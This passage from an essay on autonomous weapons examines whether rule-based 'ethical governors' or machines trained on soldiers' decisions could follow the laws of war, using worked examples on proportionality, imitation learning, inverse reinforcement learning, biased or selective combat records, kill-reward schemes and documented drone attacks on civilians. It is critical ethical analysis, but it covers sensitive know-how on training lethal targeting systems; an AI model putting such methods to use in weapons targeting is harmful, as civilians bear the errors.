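Howard is right if the drone's map marked the building as a hospital. A machine can check every proposed attack against such a map, even under time pressure. But if the military believed the building was a Taliban base and someone had entered it in the machine's data as one, the governor would have detected no violation.

The governor receives a classification, such as "combatant", and a number for how certain the machine is, but does not observe the battlefield itself. Arkin's team acknowledged that their work rests on the major assumption that machines will eventually identify targets accurately in the confusion of war. The simulated drone identified the enemy correctly in both tests, so they show that the code can apply its rules to correct facts, but not that a machine could establish those facts in the first place.

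The certainty figure can also be wrong. An army might set the threshold at 95 per cent, using sensors whose figures had proved accurate in open desert. In a village, where farmers carry long tools and fighters wear ordinary clothes, the same sensors might report 97 per cent certainty but be right only 80 times in 100. The governor would allow all of these attacks, and 20 in every 100 would be on civilians.

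Proportionality raises a different problem, because even perfect sensors could not measure what the rule compares. To find the least harmful option, the governor has to combine deaths and damaged buildings into one figure. Take two ways of attacking the same target. One has an expected toll of 0.5 civilian deaths and leaves all homes intact, while the other has an expected toll of 0.1 deaths and wrecks 20 homes. The formula might be:

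harm = deaths + w × homes

If *w* is 0.01, the first option scores 0.5 and the second 0.3, so the machine wrecks the homes. If *w* is 0.05, the second option scores 1.1, so the machine puts more lives at risk instead. The law does not specify a value for *w*.

Weighing civilian harm against military advantage is harder still, since nobody can express the value of a bridge in dead civilians. Arkin's team used a table that allows no civilian harm for targets of importance 1, low harm for importance 2, medium harm for 3 and 4, and high harm for 5. The team said these values were purely hypothetical, and the prototype needed some values to run. But in this design, the people who fill in the table and rate the targets judge proportionality in advance, and the machine looks up their answer.

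Giving a machine a fixed ceiling on civilian deaths isn't necessarily worse than what happens now, since a commander can also give a pilot one before take-off. It may even be fairer, because the machine will apply the same ceiling to every village, whatever its people look like. But a target's value can change during the mission. A bridge may be rated 5 because enemy tanks are due to cross it at noon. If the tanks turn back at eleven, destroying the bridge achieves very little, but the rating remains 5 until someone changes it. A pilot who sees the tanks turn back can work out for himself that the bridge now matters less.

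### Can morality be written as a list of rules?

Arkin could treat all of these as engineering problems. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, wanted an objection that no engineering could remove. The philosopher John Danaher sets out their first one on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, in *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015):

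1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement can be codified, that is, reduced to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Moral judgement can't be codified.
3. So an autonomous weapon can't exercise moral judgement.

The second premise draws heavily on the philosopher John McDowell, who argued that however subtle a moral code was, cases would turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". For example, the rule "do not shoot a man who has thrown away his rifle" needs an exception for a man running to a machine gun. That exception needs its own exception for a man running to a wounded friend beside the gun. Someone watching may know at once what the man is doing, but would struggle to list every such case.

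Some philosophers, such as Jonathan Dancy, go further and deny that good moral judgement involves general principles. But one can accept the second premise without agreeing with Dancy. John Stuart Mill believed in a single supreme principle, the promotion of happiness, and still thought that any rules of conduct people wrote would need exceptions.

Danaher finds the premise plausible but isn't certain of it. Purves and his co-authors had replied to a similar worry that their claims, if true, hold for every machine that anyone could ever build. They wanted an objection that broad, but its breadth gives us no further reason to believe it. The first premise seems weaker to Danaher. Engineers might avoid having to write the list by getting a machine to infer moral principles from a large set of sample cases, or eventually by copying the workings of a human brain in silicon.

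The argument also leaves open whether a machine without moral judgement might do less wrong than a soldier. Danaher imagines a soldier who has good moral judgement but is slow and often misreads the scene, so he picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time. A machine with no moral judgement but better perception picks the wrong target 5 per cent of the time. It is hard to tell the people in the village to prefer the soldier. Purves and colleagues concede that machines might make fewer mistakes of fact and execution. Their main reply is a second objection, that a machine would not act for the right reasons.

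Arkin's governor is meant to keep attacks within the law, so it does not have to exercise moral judgement. The law requires less than morality does. For example, a soldier who spares civilians only because he fears a court martial has still obeyed the law. The laws of war are also largely written down as rules already. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, goes much further than Arkin and defends letting machines formulate, administer and enforce law, including by implication the law of war.

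### What it takes to follow a law

Written law still needs someone to interpret it. Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, argues that following the law is much harder than it looks, because people do it so well that they don't notice what they are doing. Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy, accepts that reducing avoidable harm would be an excellent reason to adopt autonomous weapons. His doubts are about what a machine would have to understand to follow the law.

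Laws vary widely in how specific they are. A computer instruction such as "if the value is 1, write 0" needs no interpretation, whereas "treat people with respect" applies to countless situations without specifying any of them. Most laws fall somewhere in between, and a person who follows them has to handle specific and general ones together.

The general rules also depend on vague words. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires forces at sea and in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. This could restrict them severely or hardly at all, depending on how high a standard "reasonable" sets. Schieman cites research suggesting that everyday use of the word depends on social norms, which vary between communities. When he tells his son not to hit people, he means something like "unless they are hurting you", and he finds even that rule hard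 to state precisely.

Finally, laws depend on one another. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". Lawyers have generally read this as a ban on wartime assassination, which someone who read only that sentence would be unlikely to guess. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry the red cross or red crescent. Schieman adds that in recent counterinsurgencies, the rules of engagement often allowed soldiers to attack unmarked civilian vehicles that seemed to be helping the wounded, because insurgents used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. He considers this legally justifiable, but the people in those vehicles may have been doing what the protection is meant to encourage. A soldier who understood that purpose might hesitate to attack, even though a governor that checked only for the marking would find no prohibition.

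Arkin's side has a good reply to much of this. A machine doesn't need to find the exact boundary of the law if its builders keep it well inside. They could forbid it to attack any vehicle that has picked up a wounded person, or to attack at all if it predicts even one civilian death. The army would have to give up some lawful attacks, but the builders wouldn't need a theory of what "reasonable" means. This seems workable in the narrow missions that Arkin recommends, where there are few civilians, but it works less well in a city. An enemy who learned that the machine never fires near civilians would stay near them, and commanders would be under pressure to relax the rule. Once they allow some civilian deaths, they face the problem of proportionality again, because they have to say how many.

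Even a strict rule covers only the situations that the people who wrote it thought of. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. One of several causes was that the car's designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

### Obeying the law without representing it

Schieman also considers training a machine on examples of lawful conduct, without programming in the written law. Commanders may not care whether it follows the law in any deep sense, as long as its attacks are lawful. He has some sympathy for this approach, because if it worked, everyone in a war might be much better off.

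He worries that such a machine might comply by accident. As he types in his office with his shoes on, he is complying with an imaginary rule that people must wear shoes at the computer, but the rule has no influence on him, and he might take his shoes off tomorrow. A machine trained on lawful attacks would learn a pattern that resembles the rule that soldiers must never target civilians, but not the rule itself. Perhaps it would learn that they don't target civilians when other things are equal. The pattern and the rule may give the same answer in every training example but different answers in a situation the examples never included. Since nobody can fully read what a trained system has learned, no one could be sure in advance which of the two it had learned.

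He adds that trained systems handle cases similar to their examples well but new ones badly. That was a fairer description when he wrote it, soon after the release of ChatGPT, than it is now. Current language models handle a far wider range of unfamiliar tasks, and they can quote the Geneva Conventions and discuss how an article applies to a particular attack. But many soldiers have broken laws they could explain, and a machine might too, so the worry about accidental compliance remains. This worry is most serious for a machine with wide discretion. If a machine can only do a few things, engineers can test it on a large share of the situations it will meet.

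### Is ethics a problem for engineers?

Elke Schwarz, who has warned with Neil Renic about killing without anger, objects to trying to solve the moral problem in software. In her chapter "Engineering Moral Failure?" in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis, eds., 2025), she argues that debates about autonomous weapons increasingly treat ethics as a kind of calculation, in which moral questions become variables and a good design produces the right answer.

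One of Schwarz's examples is a principle from the philosopher Eric Riesen. Roughly, it requires whoever orders someone to achieve a good goal to choose the means that spares that person physical, moral and psychological risk, unless this would "violate the demands of justice" or "make the world worse". The principle has the form of a computer instruction, but Schwarz points out that it is unclear what those conditions mean or how anyone would measure them. The governor's code has the same weakness where it checks whether the harm is too high for the importance of the target, because its exact logic relies on numbers that someone had to make up.

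Schwarz also argues that being a moral agent involves more than obeying rules. Following the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, she says moral agents reflect on their rules and struggle when those rules conflict. They do this as people who can be hurt and who expect others to judge their actions. A machine that carries out an optimisation does something else, even if it reaches the same decision.

This is a good reason not to call the governor ethical in the way a person is. It is a weaker reason not to install one, since seat belts are useful without moral agency. Her more practical concern is "agency laundering", a term she borrows for when people obscure their own responsibility by inserting a technical system into their decisions. An officer who sees that the governor has permitted an attack may consider the moral question settled, although the software has only checked a list. Arkin's responsibility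 advisor is supposed to prevent this by making someone accept responsibility beforehand. Nobody can tell from a simulation whether it would, or whether it would become one more box that operators tick.

### From written rules to examples

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Schwarz quotes, warned in 1954 that a decision-making machine that cannot learn will be "completely literal minded". He did not think learning would make such machines safe, since a machine that learns will "in no way be obliged" to decide as people would have. But learning does offer a way to handle terms that programmers cannot define. An officer may be unable to say how many civilian lives a bridge is worth, but still be certain that destroying it while a wedding party is crossing would be excessive. Engineers could train a program on thousands of such judgements without defining "excessive", much as the tomato sorter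 learned from labelled tomatoes. The program's weights would then come from experienced people's decisions in particular cases, instead of from a table that its designers invented.

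## How could a machine learn from combat decisions?

Training a machine on soldiers' decisions could teach it things they know but can't put into rules. An experienced soldier may recognize a man at the edge of a field as a farmer from his walk, the tool on his shoulder and the children who haven't run away from him. If an engineer asked the soldier for a rule, he would probably give a short, bad one. A program trained on thousands of his decisions might pick up what he left out.

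This hope is reasonable only if the decisions were good and the record contains the information the soldier relied on. Suppose he held fire because he heard children laughing behind a wall. A program trained on silent video could not learn why this case differed from another that looked the same.

Engineers have three main methods of learning from people's choices, and a toy case can show how they differ. A guard at a bridge sees a man walking towards him in the dark with something long in his hand. The guard can either fire or hold fire. Two estimates, both invented here, describe his situation:

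- *t* is the number of guards' lives that firing is likely to save.
- *c* is the number of civilian lives that firing is likely to cost.

If there is a 20 per cent chance that the man is a farmer with a rake, and nobody else is near, *c* is 0.2.

### Imitation learning

Imitation learning trains a system to choose what people chose in the same situation. The training data are a list of situations (*s*), each with the action (*a*) that a person took. The program has adjustable settings, written θ, which fix how probable it considers each action. In the tomato sorter, the settings were the two weights. Training searches for the settings that make the recorded choices most probable:

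best θ = the θ that maximises P(a₁ | s₁, θ) × P(a₂ | s₂, θ) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, θ)

Here P(a₁ | s₁, θ) is the probability that the program, with settings θ, gives to the first recorded action in the first recorded situation.

Suppose ten guards met the same situation at the bridge, and two fired and eight held fire. If the program gives firing a probability of *p*, then the probability of the whole record is p² × (1 − p)⁸. This is about 0.0010 if *p* is 0.5, 0.0043 if *p* is 0.1, and 0.0067, its highest possible value, if *p* is 0.2. So the program learns that guards fire 20 per cent of the time in this situation. If the engineers then have it take the more probable action, it will hold fire every time.

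Real situations never repeat exactly, so the program needs settings that give similar answers in similar situations. A machine could in this way pick up a judgement that nobody has written down. But the program learns only what the guards did, not why. Suppose all the harmless men in the record were farmers with rakes. If the army then puts the machine at a bridge where fishermen walk past with rods, nothing guarantees that it will treat a rod like a rake. Schieman was worried about this kind of accidental compliance.

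### Inverse reinforcement learning

A machine that had the guards' reasons might cope better with the fishermen. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from people's choices the goals that would explain them, and the machine then pursues those goals. At the bridge, the guards might be weighing their own lives against the lives of civilians:

value of firing = t − w × c

value of holding fire = 0

The unknown number *w* is how many guards' lives a guard treats as equal to one civilian life. People do not always choose the action that they value more, so the method assumes only that they tend to. The usual formula is:

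P(fire) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (t − w × c)))

Here *e* is a constant, about 2.718, and *k* measures how consistently people follow their values. If firing and holding fire are equally valuable, the formula gives a one-half probability of firing. As firing becomes more valuable, that probability rises towards 1. Training adjusts *w* and *k* to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

For example, guards might face two situations, each with a 20 per cent chance that the man is a farmer (*c* = 0.2). In the first, he is already close, firing would save an expected 0.6 guards' lives, and 80 per cent of guards fire. In the second, he is far away, firing would save only 0.2 lives, and 80 per cent hold fire. The first result suggests that *w* is probably below 3, because above 3 firing would have a negative value. The second suggests that it is probably above 1. The best fit is exactly 2,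 so by this method's estimate the guards count one civilian life as much as two of their own.

The machine can now decide a case that no guard ever faced. Suppose two people are approaching, one of them possibly a child, so that *t* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.4. Firing has a value of 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.3, so the machine holds fire. It would do the same for a fisherman, as long as another part of its software identified him as probably a civilian.

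It is hard to infer soldiers' goals from their choices because many different goals can explain the same choices. If an officer was watching every time a guard held fire, the guards may have cared about civilians or about avoiding a court martial. Both goals fit the record equally well, but they would lead to different actions when no officer is there. More data of the same kind won't settle which is right. The engineers would need records of what guards do when nobody is watching, or would have to decide for themselves which goal is more plausible.

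The method also assumes that people mostly act on what they value. A guard who fires in fury may care about civilians as much as anyone, but the calculation treats his shot as evidence that he doesn't. Innocent mistakes also distort the result. Suppose a guard takes a rake for a rifle and fires, but the record correctly lists a rake. Because the calculation assumes that he saw what the record contains, the result is that he was willing to kill a farmer who posed no threat.

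### Learning from comparisons

Engineers can also ask people which of two actions is better, instead of watching what they do. Developers of chatbots have used this method widely, by asking people which of two answers they prefer. For the bridge, reviewers would read a description or watch a recording, and then choose between "fire" and "hold fire". The program learns a score, *r*, for each action, such that the action people prefer tends to get the higher one:

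P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two actions have equal scores, reviewers should be evenly split between them. If 9 out of 10 reviewers prefer holding fire to firing, the score for holding fire has to be about 2.2 higher, since the formula gives 0.9 for that difference. The program adjusts the scores over thousands of such comparisons, and the machine then takes the action with the highest score.

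This method is attractive because it separates judging an action from taking it. A guard who fired in panic may say the next day that he should have waited. Imitation learning would train the machine on his shot, whereas a comparison would train it on his considered opinion. Reviewers are also in no danger, can take their time, and can be chosen for their good judgement, though who the better teachers are is a separate question.

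On the other hand, a reviewer at a desk may be too harsh on a guard who had two seconds to decide, or too casual about a death seen on a screen. Comparisons also rank only the options offered. If reviewers choose between firing at once and firing after a warning, most will choose the warning, and the machine will learn to give one. It won't learn that both actions were wrong unless reviewers can also choose to hold fire.

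### What the archives contain

All three methods need data. Ukraine and Russia have both built large archives of combat footage for training AI, and their published descriptions are mostly about recognising things. The figures in the table come from these sources:

- For Avengers Labs, a platform of the Ukrainian defence ministry, they come from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* and, for the firms with access, from Fakti.bg.
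- For Brave1 Dataroom, which several Ukrainian government bodies created with the American company Palantir, they come from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.
- For OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system that stores video from the front, they come from a Reuters report of December 2024, ThePrint's *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*.
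- For the Russian defence ministry's service, they come from Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*, a Ukrainian news report of 12 October 2026.

| Archive | Contents | Published size | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avengers Labs | Labelled images of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aerial targets | 5 million frames | About 30 Ukrainian companies, with up to 12 British ones to follow |
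| Brave1 Dataroom | Ordinary and thermal images, notably of aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones | None | More than 100 Ukrainian companies |
| OCHI | Video from more than 15,000 drone crews | 2 million hours | Ukrainian commanders, with foreign allies interested |
| Russian service | Video of the results of drone operations | None | More than 40 organisations |

Ukraine announced on 12 March 2026 that it would open its battlefield data to allies (The Straits Times, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*). Britain was the first to get access to Avengers Labs, under an agreement of 24 August (UK government, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*). A month later, its defence ministry invited companies to apply. They will work inside a secure system and can't download the footage, which Ukraine anonymises and releases only after a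 delay (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). The data are free, but according to Fakti.bg, companies have to license any software they develop using the data to the Ukrainian army.

The ministry says that Avengers Labs holds five million frames, or still images. Some press accounts say five million videos, which would be far more material, since a minute of video contains more than a thousand frames. The ministry is more likely to be right about its own archive. It also says that a system trained on these images finds 70 per cent of enemy targets in drone video and processes more than 100,000 video streams a month. It does not say how often the system marks something that isn't a target.

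UNIAN's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, a summary of reporting by *The New York Times*, explains how the labels in Avengers Labs end up in a weapon. A company first decides what its drone should destroy and collects thousands of images of that kind of target. It trains a model on them and counts false detections and missed targets. If the results are good enough, the company can load the model into a drone's fire-control computer, where a category such as "tanks" becomes an item on the weapon's menu. A soldier selects the category and launches the drone.

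In this arrangement, the machine learns to recognise tanks, while the soldier decides that tanks in this area are worth attacking. This is least troubling for the aerial targets in Brave1 Dataroom, because a Shahed drone has nobody on board. Tanks are nearly always lawful targets too. "Infantry" is a much worse label for a weapon because it also covers soldiers who are surrendering or badly wounded, so even perfect recognition of infantry would not determine whether to fire.

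None of the published descriptions of these archives mentions a system trained on decisions to fire or hold fire, though a few statements come close. Oleksandr Dmitriev, the founder of OCHI, told Reuters that his footage could teach combat tactics, and called it "experience which can be turned into mathematics". But his example was the angles and trajectories at which weapons work best, which would help a machine hit a target but not decide whether to attack it. A British defence source told Janes (2026) that the UK was considering using the Ukrainian data for "decision support" as well as for identifying targets, but did not say which decisions. Armies have good reason to keep such projects secret, so the lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that none exists.

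The raw material already exists. UNIAN reports that Avengers Labs also contains a great deal of unedited footage of small drones catching up with Russian soldiers and killing them. Each clip records a situation and what someone chose to do in it, whether or not the archive labels the choice. Anyone training a machine on these choices would first have to ask how well the records represent what people decide in combat.

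### Decisions that leave no record

A decision to fire leaves an explosion, a report and often a video, while a decision to hold fire usually leaves no trace. For example, a guard who lets a man cross a bridge may have forgotten him by morning.

Selective record-keeping can distort the training data even if every decision was right. Suppose guards at the bridge met 100 people, fired at 20 who were attackers, and let the other 80 pass. The army records all 20 shootings but only 4 of the 80 people who passed, so guards fire in 20 of the 24 recorded cases, or 83 per cent. A program trained by imitation learning to predict how often guards fire would predict 83 per cent, when the true figure was 20 per cent. If the recorded details clearly separated attackers from farmers, the program might still get the easy cases right. In doubtful cases it would be far too likely to fire, and so would behave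 worse than any of the guards it learned from.

The effect on inverse reinforcement learning is stranger. In the earlier example, the guards valued civilian lives at twice their own, but the evidence that *w* was above 1 came from those who held fire. If their decisions aren't recorded, only the shootings remain, and every reduction in *w* makes the shootings more probable. Unless the engineers set a lower limit, the calculation will push *w* past 0, where civilian lives count for nothing, to negative values, where killing civilians counts as a benefit.

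Engineers can correct the imbalance if they know what share of decisions to hold fire the army records. If it records 1 in 20, they can count each recorded decision 20 times, so the 4 recorded cases represent all 80. This works only if those 4 resemble the other 76. They probably won't, because a guard is more likely to report a case in which he nearly fired than one in which he saw a farmer he knew.

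OCHI doesn't avoid the problem, although it stores what drones see over whole flights, including the hours when nobody attacks anything. When a drone passes a man in a field, the video doesn't show whether the pilot decided to spare him, never noticed him, or had nothing left to drop, so labeling the clip "hold fire" would be a guess. Footage that documents the results of strikes, like the video in the Russian service, is even less useful for this purpose because it mostly exists where someone attacked.

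Reviewers could compare choices and mark holding fire as the better one in a scene where the guard fired, so a machine could learn restraint even if nobody held fire at the time. They could also judge invented scenes. But if they see only recordings that the army kept because something exploded, they will see few of the ordinary encounters in which a decent soldier lets people go by.

### Points for confirmed hits

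Choices also depend on what the army rewards. Ukraine's drone units compete for points, which they earn for each Russian soldier they kill or incapacitate and each weapon or vehicle they destroy. They can spend these points on more drones in a government online shop. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game, with points and prizes for kills* (2026), a *Washington Post* report, says that units must support each claim with at least two videos, and that Ukrainian officials believe the scheme is the only one of its kind. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has since extended it to reconnaissance, snipers and other operations, and its minister at the time, Mykhailo Fedorov, described it as "a direct incentive".

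The government changes the point values as the war changes. In autumn 2025 it doubled the reward for an infantryman, from 6 points to 12 according to The Independent. Enemy drone pilots are now worth twice as much as infantrymen. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads the agency behind the scheme, explained that the Russians had pulled their equipment back from the front and were sending small groups of infantry forward instead. At least 400 drone units were taking part, and they killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024.

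The higher reward may explain part of this increase, but we can't tell how much from the figures. If the Russians were sending forward more infantry and fewer vehicles, Ukrainian pilots would have hit more infantry whatever the reward. It is also lawful to attack enemy soldiers who are still fighting. An army that demands two videos of every hit has better evidence of what its units do than most armies in history, and none of these reports describes pilots attacking civilians for points.

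A machine that learns from video of soldiers' choices has no record of the rewards that partly motivated them. Suppose the guards at the bridge still count one civilian life as two of their own. In one situation *t* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.2, so firing has a value of 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 and they hold fire. Then the army promises extra equipment for every attacker they kill, and they value that equipment at 0.2 of a guard's life. Firing now has a value of 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.1, so they fire. An engineer who didn't know about the reward would infer that 0.3 − 0.2 × *w* was positive, and so that *w* was below 1.5. The machine would learn that the guards value civilians less than before, although *w* is still 2.

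An engineer who knew about the reward could include it in the formula. But Ukraine keeps most of its point values secret and regularly adds new targets and values, so a foreign company would struggle to tell which values applied when a pilot made a particular attack.

The scheme may also affect whose decisions a record contains. Suppose two crews start with ten drones each, and one attacks whenever it can while the other turns back if it is unsure. The first crew earns more points, buys more drones and makes more attacks the next month, so after half a year it may have contributed several times as many videos as the careful one. The number of hits doesn't show whether the first crew is more skilful or more reckless. If it is only more skilful, its extra influence would do no harm. The published accounts mention no points for turning back from a doubtful target.

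One entry in the competition shows how little a machine can learn from a confirmed hit. In April 2026 a Ukrainian drone flew at a Russian soldier in a field. He saw it only at the last moment, threw his hands above his head and began to run, and the video stopped. A second drone filmed his body. He was apparently an infantryman, worth 12 points. The report describes him as panicking and doesn't mention an attempt to surrender, and a man who runs may not be surrendering. But a pilot or a lawyer might want to consider his raised hands, which a record of only "infantryman" and "hit" omits. A program trained on the full video would have the raised hands in its data, but the data would also present the strike as the right response.

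### Who counts as a fighter?

In the bridge example, *c* depends on how likely it is that the man is a civilian, and someone has to decide who counts as one. If the army counts everyone out after curfew as a fighter, then *c* is 0 for the farmer with the rake. A machine could learn the right value of *w* and still kill him, because *w* would be multiplied by 0.

Critics say that this happened with Lavender, the Israeli program that recommends targets to an analyst. *+972 Magazine*'s April 2024 account relies on anonymous Israeli intelligence sources. According to Fortune (2024), the program scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, based on a comparison with people the army already considered members of Hamas. GZERO Media reports that the army supplied data on known operatives, including their locations, social media profiles and phone information, and the software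 looked for people with similar profiles.

What the system learns then depends on who was in the first group. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that some of the data came from employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. Fortune reports that the training data also included civil defence workers, who put out fires and dig survivors out of collapsed buildings.

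Suppose an army labels 100 people "fighter", but 20 of them are rescue workers who all use the same radio network. One in 5 of the labelled fighters uses this network, but almost nobody else in the city does. A program trained on these labels will treat the network as a strong sign that someone is a fighter, and will give high scores to other rescue workers who weren't in the training data. If the army tests the program on people it has labelled in the same way, these high scores will look like successes. With correct labels, the program would have found that no fighter used the network.

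In a statement to *The Guardian*, the Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one, and said Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. If that is true, Lavender did not learn from examples and is no evidence about machines that do. Although the sources were anonymous and outsiders can't inspect the program, the sources described the training data in some detail, including faults that reflect badly on their own side. This makes their account more credible than a bare accusation. Human Rights Watch (2024) also found that four digital tools the Israeli army was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

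The same investigation is also relevant to records of proportionality decisions. According to a copy in the AI Incident Database, two sources said that in the first weeks of the war, the army permitted the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for every junior Hamas member marked by Lavender. Previously, it had authorised no civilian deaths in attacks on low-ranking militants. The army told *The Guardian* that its procedures required a separate assessment of each target.

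If the sources are right, a machine trained on the strikes this army approved before the war would learn that killing a junior militant is not worth one civilian life, while a machine trained on those from the first weeks of the war would learn that it is worth fifteen. Yet the officers' reading of the law might not have changed, and some may have followed the new limit while thinking it far too high. The label "approved" reflects orders as much as judgement, and the machine would have no way to tell which it was copying.

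### What an unlawful operator's record would contain

The worst case for learning from combat is a unit that attacks civilians on purpose. Since July 2024, Russian drone crews in the Ukrainian province of Kherson have attacked people across the Dnipro river. *They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, concluded that these attacks were war crimes and that the killings also amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. According to Ukraine's prosecutors, drones killed 146 civilians and injured 1,405 in the two districts concerned between June 2024 and 10 March 2025. In October 2025 the investigators reported that the attacks covered a wider area, spanning more than 300 kilometres (United Nations, *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity targeting civilian population through drone attacks*, 2025).

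The evidence is unusually good because the drones filmed the attacks. The Commission interviewed 91 people from the area and examined more than 300 videos, most of which had appeared on Russian Telegram channels. Russia did not answer its questions. Russian officials have accused Ukraine of similar drone attacks on civilians in Kherson, but the Commission could not corroborate this without Russian cooperation.

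Most of the attacks took place in daylight, and the operators could see their victims clearly. One drone followed a 23-year-old woman on her bicycle and dropped an explosive that injured her leg. Other drones hit buses, taxis and ambulances. The operators did not misperceive their targets, and a better camera would only have made the attacks easier to carry out.

No published source reports that anyone has trained a machine on this footage. But the footage shows what an unlawful operator's record would contain, and at first sight that record would look like a skilled operator's. The picture is sharp, the drone keeps its target in view, and the explosive lands close. One Telegram channel captioned an attack on a person in civilian clothes "Mission accomplished. Target hit," which may well be an accurate description of what the drone did.

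A machine trained on such a record by imitation learning would learn to treat a person on a bicycle as someone to attack. Inverse reinforcement learning could do worse by teaching it the operators' aim. In some incidents the operators waited until a car had stopped and the passengers had opened the doors before they dropped the explosive, which probably made the blast more lethal. Waiting makes little sense unless the aim is to kill the people in the car, so the method would correctly infer that aim. A machine that pursued it could find ways to kill that no operator in the record had tried.

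The fault is in the decisions themselves, so a better method of learning would not help. The unit's own labels would not help either. The channels declared part of the area a "red zone" and announced that any transport in it was a legitimate target. If the people who wrote those posts had labelled the videos, they would have labelled every bus a lawful target. Comparisons made by the same people would be no safer.

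An outsider who watched these videos would often see at once that something was wrong, as the investigators did. But the investigators also relied on facts that were not in the videos. They worked out where 124 of the videos were filmed, identified victims, interviewed them and the witnesses, and checked whether any soldiers or military equipment had been nearby. A clip of a car exploding on an empty road could show a murder or a lawful attack on an officer. To label it correctly, someone would have to find out who was in the car.

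## Does learning from people copy their moral failings?

Training a machine on soldiers' decisions may defeat the purpose of building it. In full, the objection is:

1. The case for autonomous weapons depends on the faults in soldiers' decisions. If soldiers always chose well, nobody would need a machine to choose better.
2. A machine that learns from soldiers' decisions will decide as they do, faults included.
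3. So such a machine will do no less wrong than soldiers, and the case for it fails.

An army has little reason to replace soldiers whose decisions are good enough for autonomous weapons to learn from. If it wants to replace them because their decisions are unacceptable, then those decisions are also bad examples for training the weapons.

The American ethicist Shannon French makes both halves of this objection in separate parts of her chapter in *War and Technology*. She writes that the core moral argument for autonomous weapons depends on human weaknesses, and that systems which learn are "vulnerable to the same biases and fallibility of humans". One of her examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was meant to pick up natural conversation from people on Twitter but soon began sending racist and antisemitic messages.

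French doubts that soldiers behave as badly as Arkin thinks. She says violations of the law are the exception in regular, disciplined units. If she is right, a machine could learn better conduct from the records of such units, but the army would also gain less by replacing their soldiers.

The second premise, that a machine that learns from soldiers will decide as they do, is the weak one. Soldiers disagree with one another, so no machine can decide as all of them do. Whether a machine decides better or worse than the soldiers it learned from depends on how their errors are distributed and how the engineers handle disagreements among the soldiers.

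### Noise and shared bias

Errors that vary from person to person or from day to day, called noise, tend to cancel out when many decisions are combined. Combining decisions doesn't remove a shared bias, which is an error that most people make in the same direction.

Suppose each soldier at a checkpoint wrongly fires at harmless drivers in 20 per cent of cases because of a moment's panic, and one soldier's panic has no connection with another's. Now let five soldiers vote on each car and fire only if at least three of them want to. The probability that they wrongly fire is:

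10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

The 10 is the number of ways exactly three of the five soldiers can panic, and the 5 is the number of ways exactly four can. Voting cuts the error rate from 20 per cent to 5.8 per cent.

Next, suppose that 70 per cent of soldiers would wrongly fire at drivers from a particular ethnic group. With 0.7 in place of 0.2 and 0.3 in place of 0.8, the formula gives 0.837. Voting makes the error more common, because most groups of five soldiers would include at least three who share the prejudice.

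Imitation learning can combine thousands of soldiers' decisions into an estimate of how often they fire. Engineers then choose how the program acts on that estimate. It can choose at random in the same proportions as the soldiers, which is called sampling, or it can always make their most common choice.

| Who decides | Wrongful shots through panic | Wrongful shots through prejudice |
|---|---|---|
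| One soldier | 20% | 70% |
| Majority of 5 soldiers | 5.8% | 83.7% |
| Majority of 25 soldiers | 0.04% | 98% |
| Program that samples | 20% | 70% |
| Program that takes the commonest choice | 0% | 100% |

The objection is therefore right about a program that samples from soldiers' choices, since it fires wrongful shots as often as they do. But a program that always takes the most common choice behaves differently from any one soldier. It avoids errors that few soldiers make, such as firing in panic, but always repeats errors that most of them make because of a shared prejudice.

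Whether that is an improvement depends on what share of the drivers belong to the disliked group. Suppose 100 harmless drivers reach the checkpoint, 10 of them from that group. Soldiers would shoot 7 of the 10 and 18 of the other 90, or 25 people in all. The program would shoot only 10 people, but those 10 would be all the members of the group. If 40 of the 100 drivers belonged to the group, the soldiers and the program would each shoot 40 people. Above that share, the program would do more harm than the soldiers, and the share is well above that for an army fighting among people whom most of its soldiers despise.

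The program may be unacceptable even if it reduces the total number of errors. French argues that the kind of error matters as well as the number. She imagines a program that helps army medics decide whom to treat first and makes fewer mistakes than they do, but consistently underestimates the chances of patients of one race. She thinks it would be wrong to use it. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths would disagree, but he would have to explain to the 10 drivers why making everyone else safer justified their certain death.

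### Models that beat their teachers

Psychologists have long compared human judges with models of those same judges, as Lewis Goldberg did in 1970. For example, a bank officer might rate how likely 60 companies are to go bankrupt, using five financial figures for each. A researcher then fits an equation that predicts the officer's ratings from those figures, without using any data on which companies failed. The equation's ratings still often predict bankruptcy slightly better than the officer's own.

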